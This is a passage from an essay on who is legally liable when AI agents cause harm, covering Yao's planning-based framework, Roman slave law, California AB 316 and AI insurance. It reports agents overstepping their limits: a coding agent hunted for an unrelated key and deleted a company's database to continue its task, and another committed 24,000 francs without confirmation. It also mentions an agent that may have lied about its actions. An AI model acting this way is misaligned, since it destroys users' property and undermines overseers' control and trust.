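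These counts include only publicly described measures, so others may exist. Of the documents, 46 were research papers, which had little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The pattern was the same in the other 17, which included technical documentation and governance frameworks. Nine of them clearly described monitoring, one described where checkpoints were placed, and none described recovery. One person did most of the coding, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between coders.

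PocketOS's experience shows the limit of the audit and why it still matters. Railway had another set of backups, kept elsewhere for disasters. Such backups can save customers' data, but customers can't plan around backups they don't know about. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether anyone could recover his data, and he was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

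### Liability when the agent has no intentions

If one of the rental firms had sued for its losses, it could not have sued the agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that the law treats an AI system as property, which cannot be a defendant or have a guilty mind. They worry that the system's independence then shields everyone else from liability, because the user gave only a general instruction and the developer did not foresee the particular act.

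In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the people who design, deploy and use AI are the responsible parties, and that the law should apply objective standards that do not depend on anyone's state of mind. A court could presume that an actor intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could impose a duty of reasonable care or strict liability.

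Under this approach, a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have let an agent access live records during a freeze, without having to decide whether Replit's agent panicked or lied. That question is about the deployment plan, and people can answer it with ordinary evidence. The approach is less helpful for choosing between defendants, because several companies may each have failed to take reasonable care.

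California has adopted part of this reasoning. Its law AB 316, approved in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously. Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that the law removes this defense but does not specify how to divide responsibility.

### Liability that follows the planning

Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law based a master's liability for his slave's business dealings on the authority he had given the slave. Slaves, like AI systems now, had no legal personality. A master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but if he had only given the slave a fund to manage, he was liable up to the value of the fund.

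Yao proposes something similar for AI agents, using rules that courts already apply to people who work together. The outcome depends on how the user and the agent shared the planning of the harmful step:

| How they planned the step | Closest existing rule | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controlled every step | Ordinary rules on tools and products | The user, or the maker if the tool was defective |
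| The user set a goal and the agent chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | Usually whoever gave the agent its unrestricted abilities |
| The agent advised and the user acted | A professional relying on a consultant | The user, unless the system hid how uncertain it was |
| The agent pursued a goal nobody had given it | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer, without proof of fault |

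In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The payment was a means to the goal he had set, so the second row applies. Yao would look first at whether the companies behind the agent had given it a spending limit or a confirmation step. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to sign contracts.

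The PocketOS deletion seems to belong in the same row, because the agent deleted the volume to continue its assigned task. Cursor and Railway would then be the main candidates for liability. PocketOS's share would depend partly on whether Crane knew what the key could do.

This emphasis on knowledge is the weakest part of the proposal. A company that types a vague instruction and never thinks about permissions shares less of the planning than one that considers them carefully. The careless company could therefore be less liable, even though stating clear limits can greatly reduce an agent's breaches. Yao could make fuller use of contractor law, which offers a partial remedy. A client can be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and a business could owe a similar duty when it chooses an agent and decides what to connect it to.

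Yao's method also depends on detailed logs, which the likely defendants often control. Yao would therefore let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor records or lost them, as the European Court of Human Rights can do with governments. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

### Should a small business pay for a model's defects?

A small business cannot inspect a model, so it seems unfair to hold it responsible for faults that even the developer did not find. Crane's complaint strengthens this objection, because PocketOS had paid for what he called the best model available, written safety rules for the project and used a product that advertised protection against destructive commands. PocketOS also could not see much of the deployment plan, which was inside its suppliers' systems.

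The objection is right about the model. A rental software company cannot discover that an agent will search unrelated files for a key, so a duty to find out would require the impossible. The objection is also right about features that a supplier controls and does not clearly explain. Railway could add a 48-hour delay for every customer at once, whereas each customer would have had to learn separately that the delay was missing.

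Several precautions require no knowledge of how a model works. A small business can keep a recent copy of its data with a different supplier and occasionally try to restore it. It can keep access keys with broad permissions away from the agent, and it can use made-up records until an app is finished. The separate copy would have saved PocketOS most of its emergency work, whether an agent, a tired employee or a fire had destroyed the data. The law already expects something close to these precautions from anyone who looks after other people's data.

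Excusing small businesses altogether would also pass the loss to customers who had even less say. The rental firms did not choose Cursor or Railway and may never have heard of either. It would be fairer to let them recover their losses from the company they paid, and let that company recover from its suppliers according to each supplier's share of the fault.

Contracts can defeat this arrangement. In a hypothetical case, a rental firm loses $100,000 and recovers all of it from a small software company. A court finds the hosting platform 80% at fault, so the software company should get $80,000 back. But the platform's terms limit its liability to $1,000, so the software company bears $99,000 of the loss. The small business really would be paying for other companies' defects, and improving its backups afterward would not reduce that loss.

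Legislators could restrict such terms where the customer had no realistic chance to negotiate them or discover the fault. Insurance is a quicker but partial answer. Yao notes that insurers have started to sell cover for AI liability, including a product for small businesses announced in March 2026. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for systems with confirmation steps and good logs. A small company that cannot judge an agent's safeguards might then learn something about them from the price of cover.
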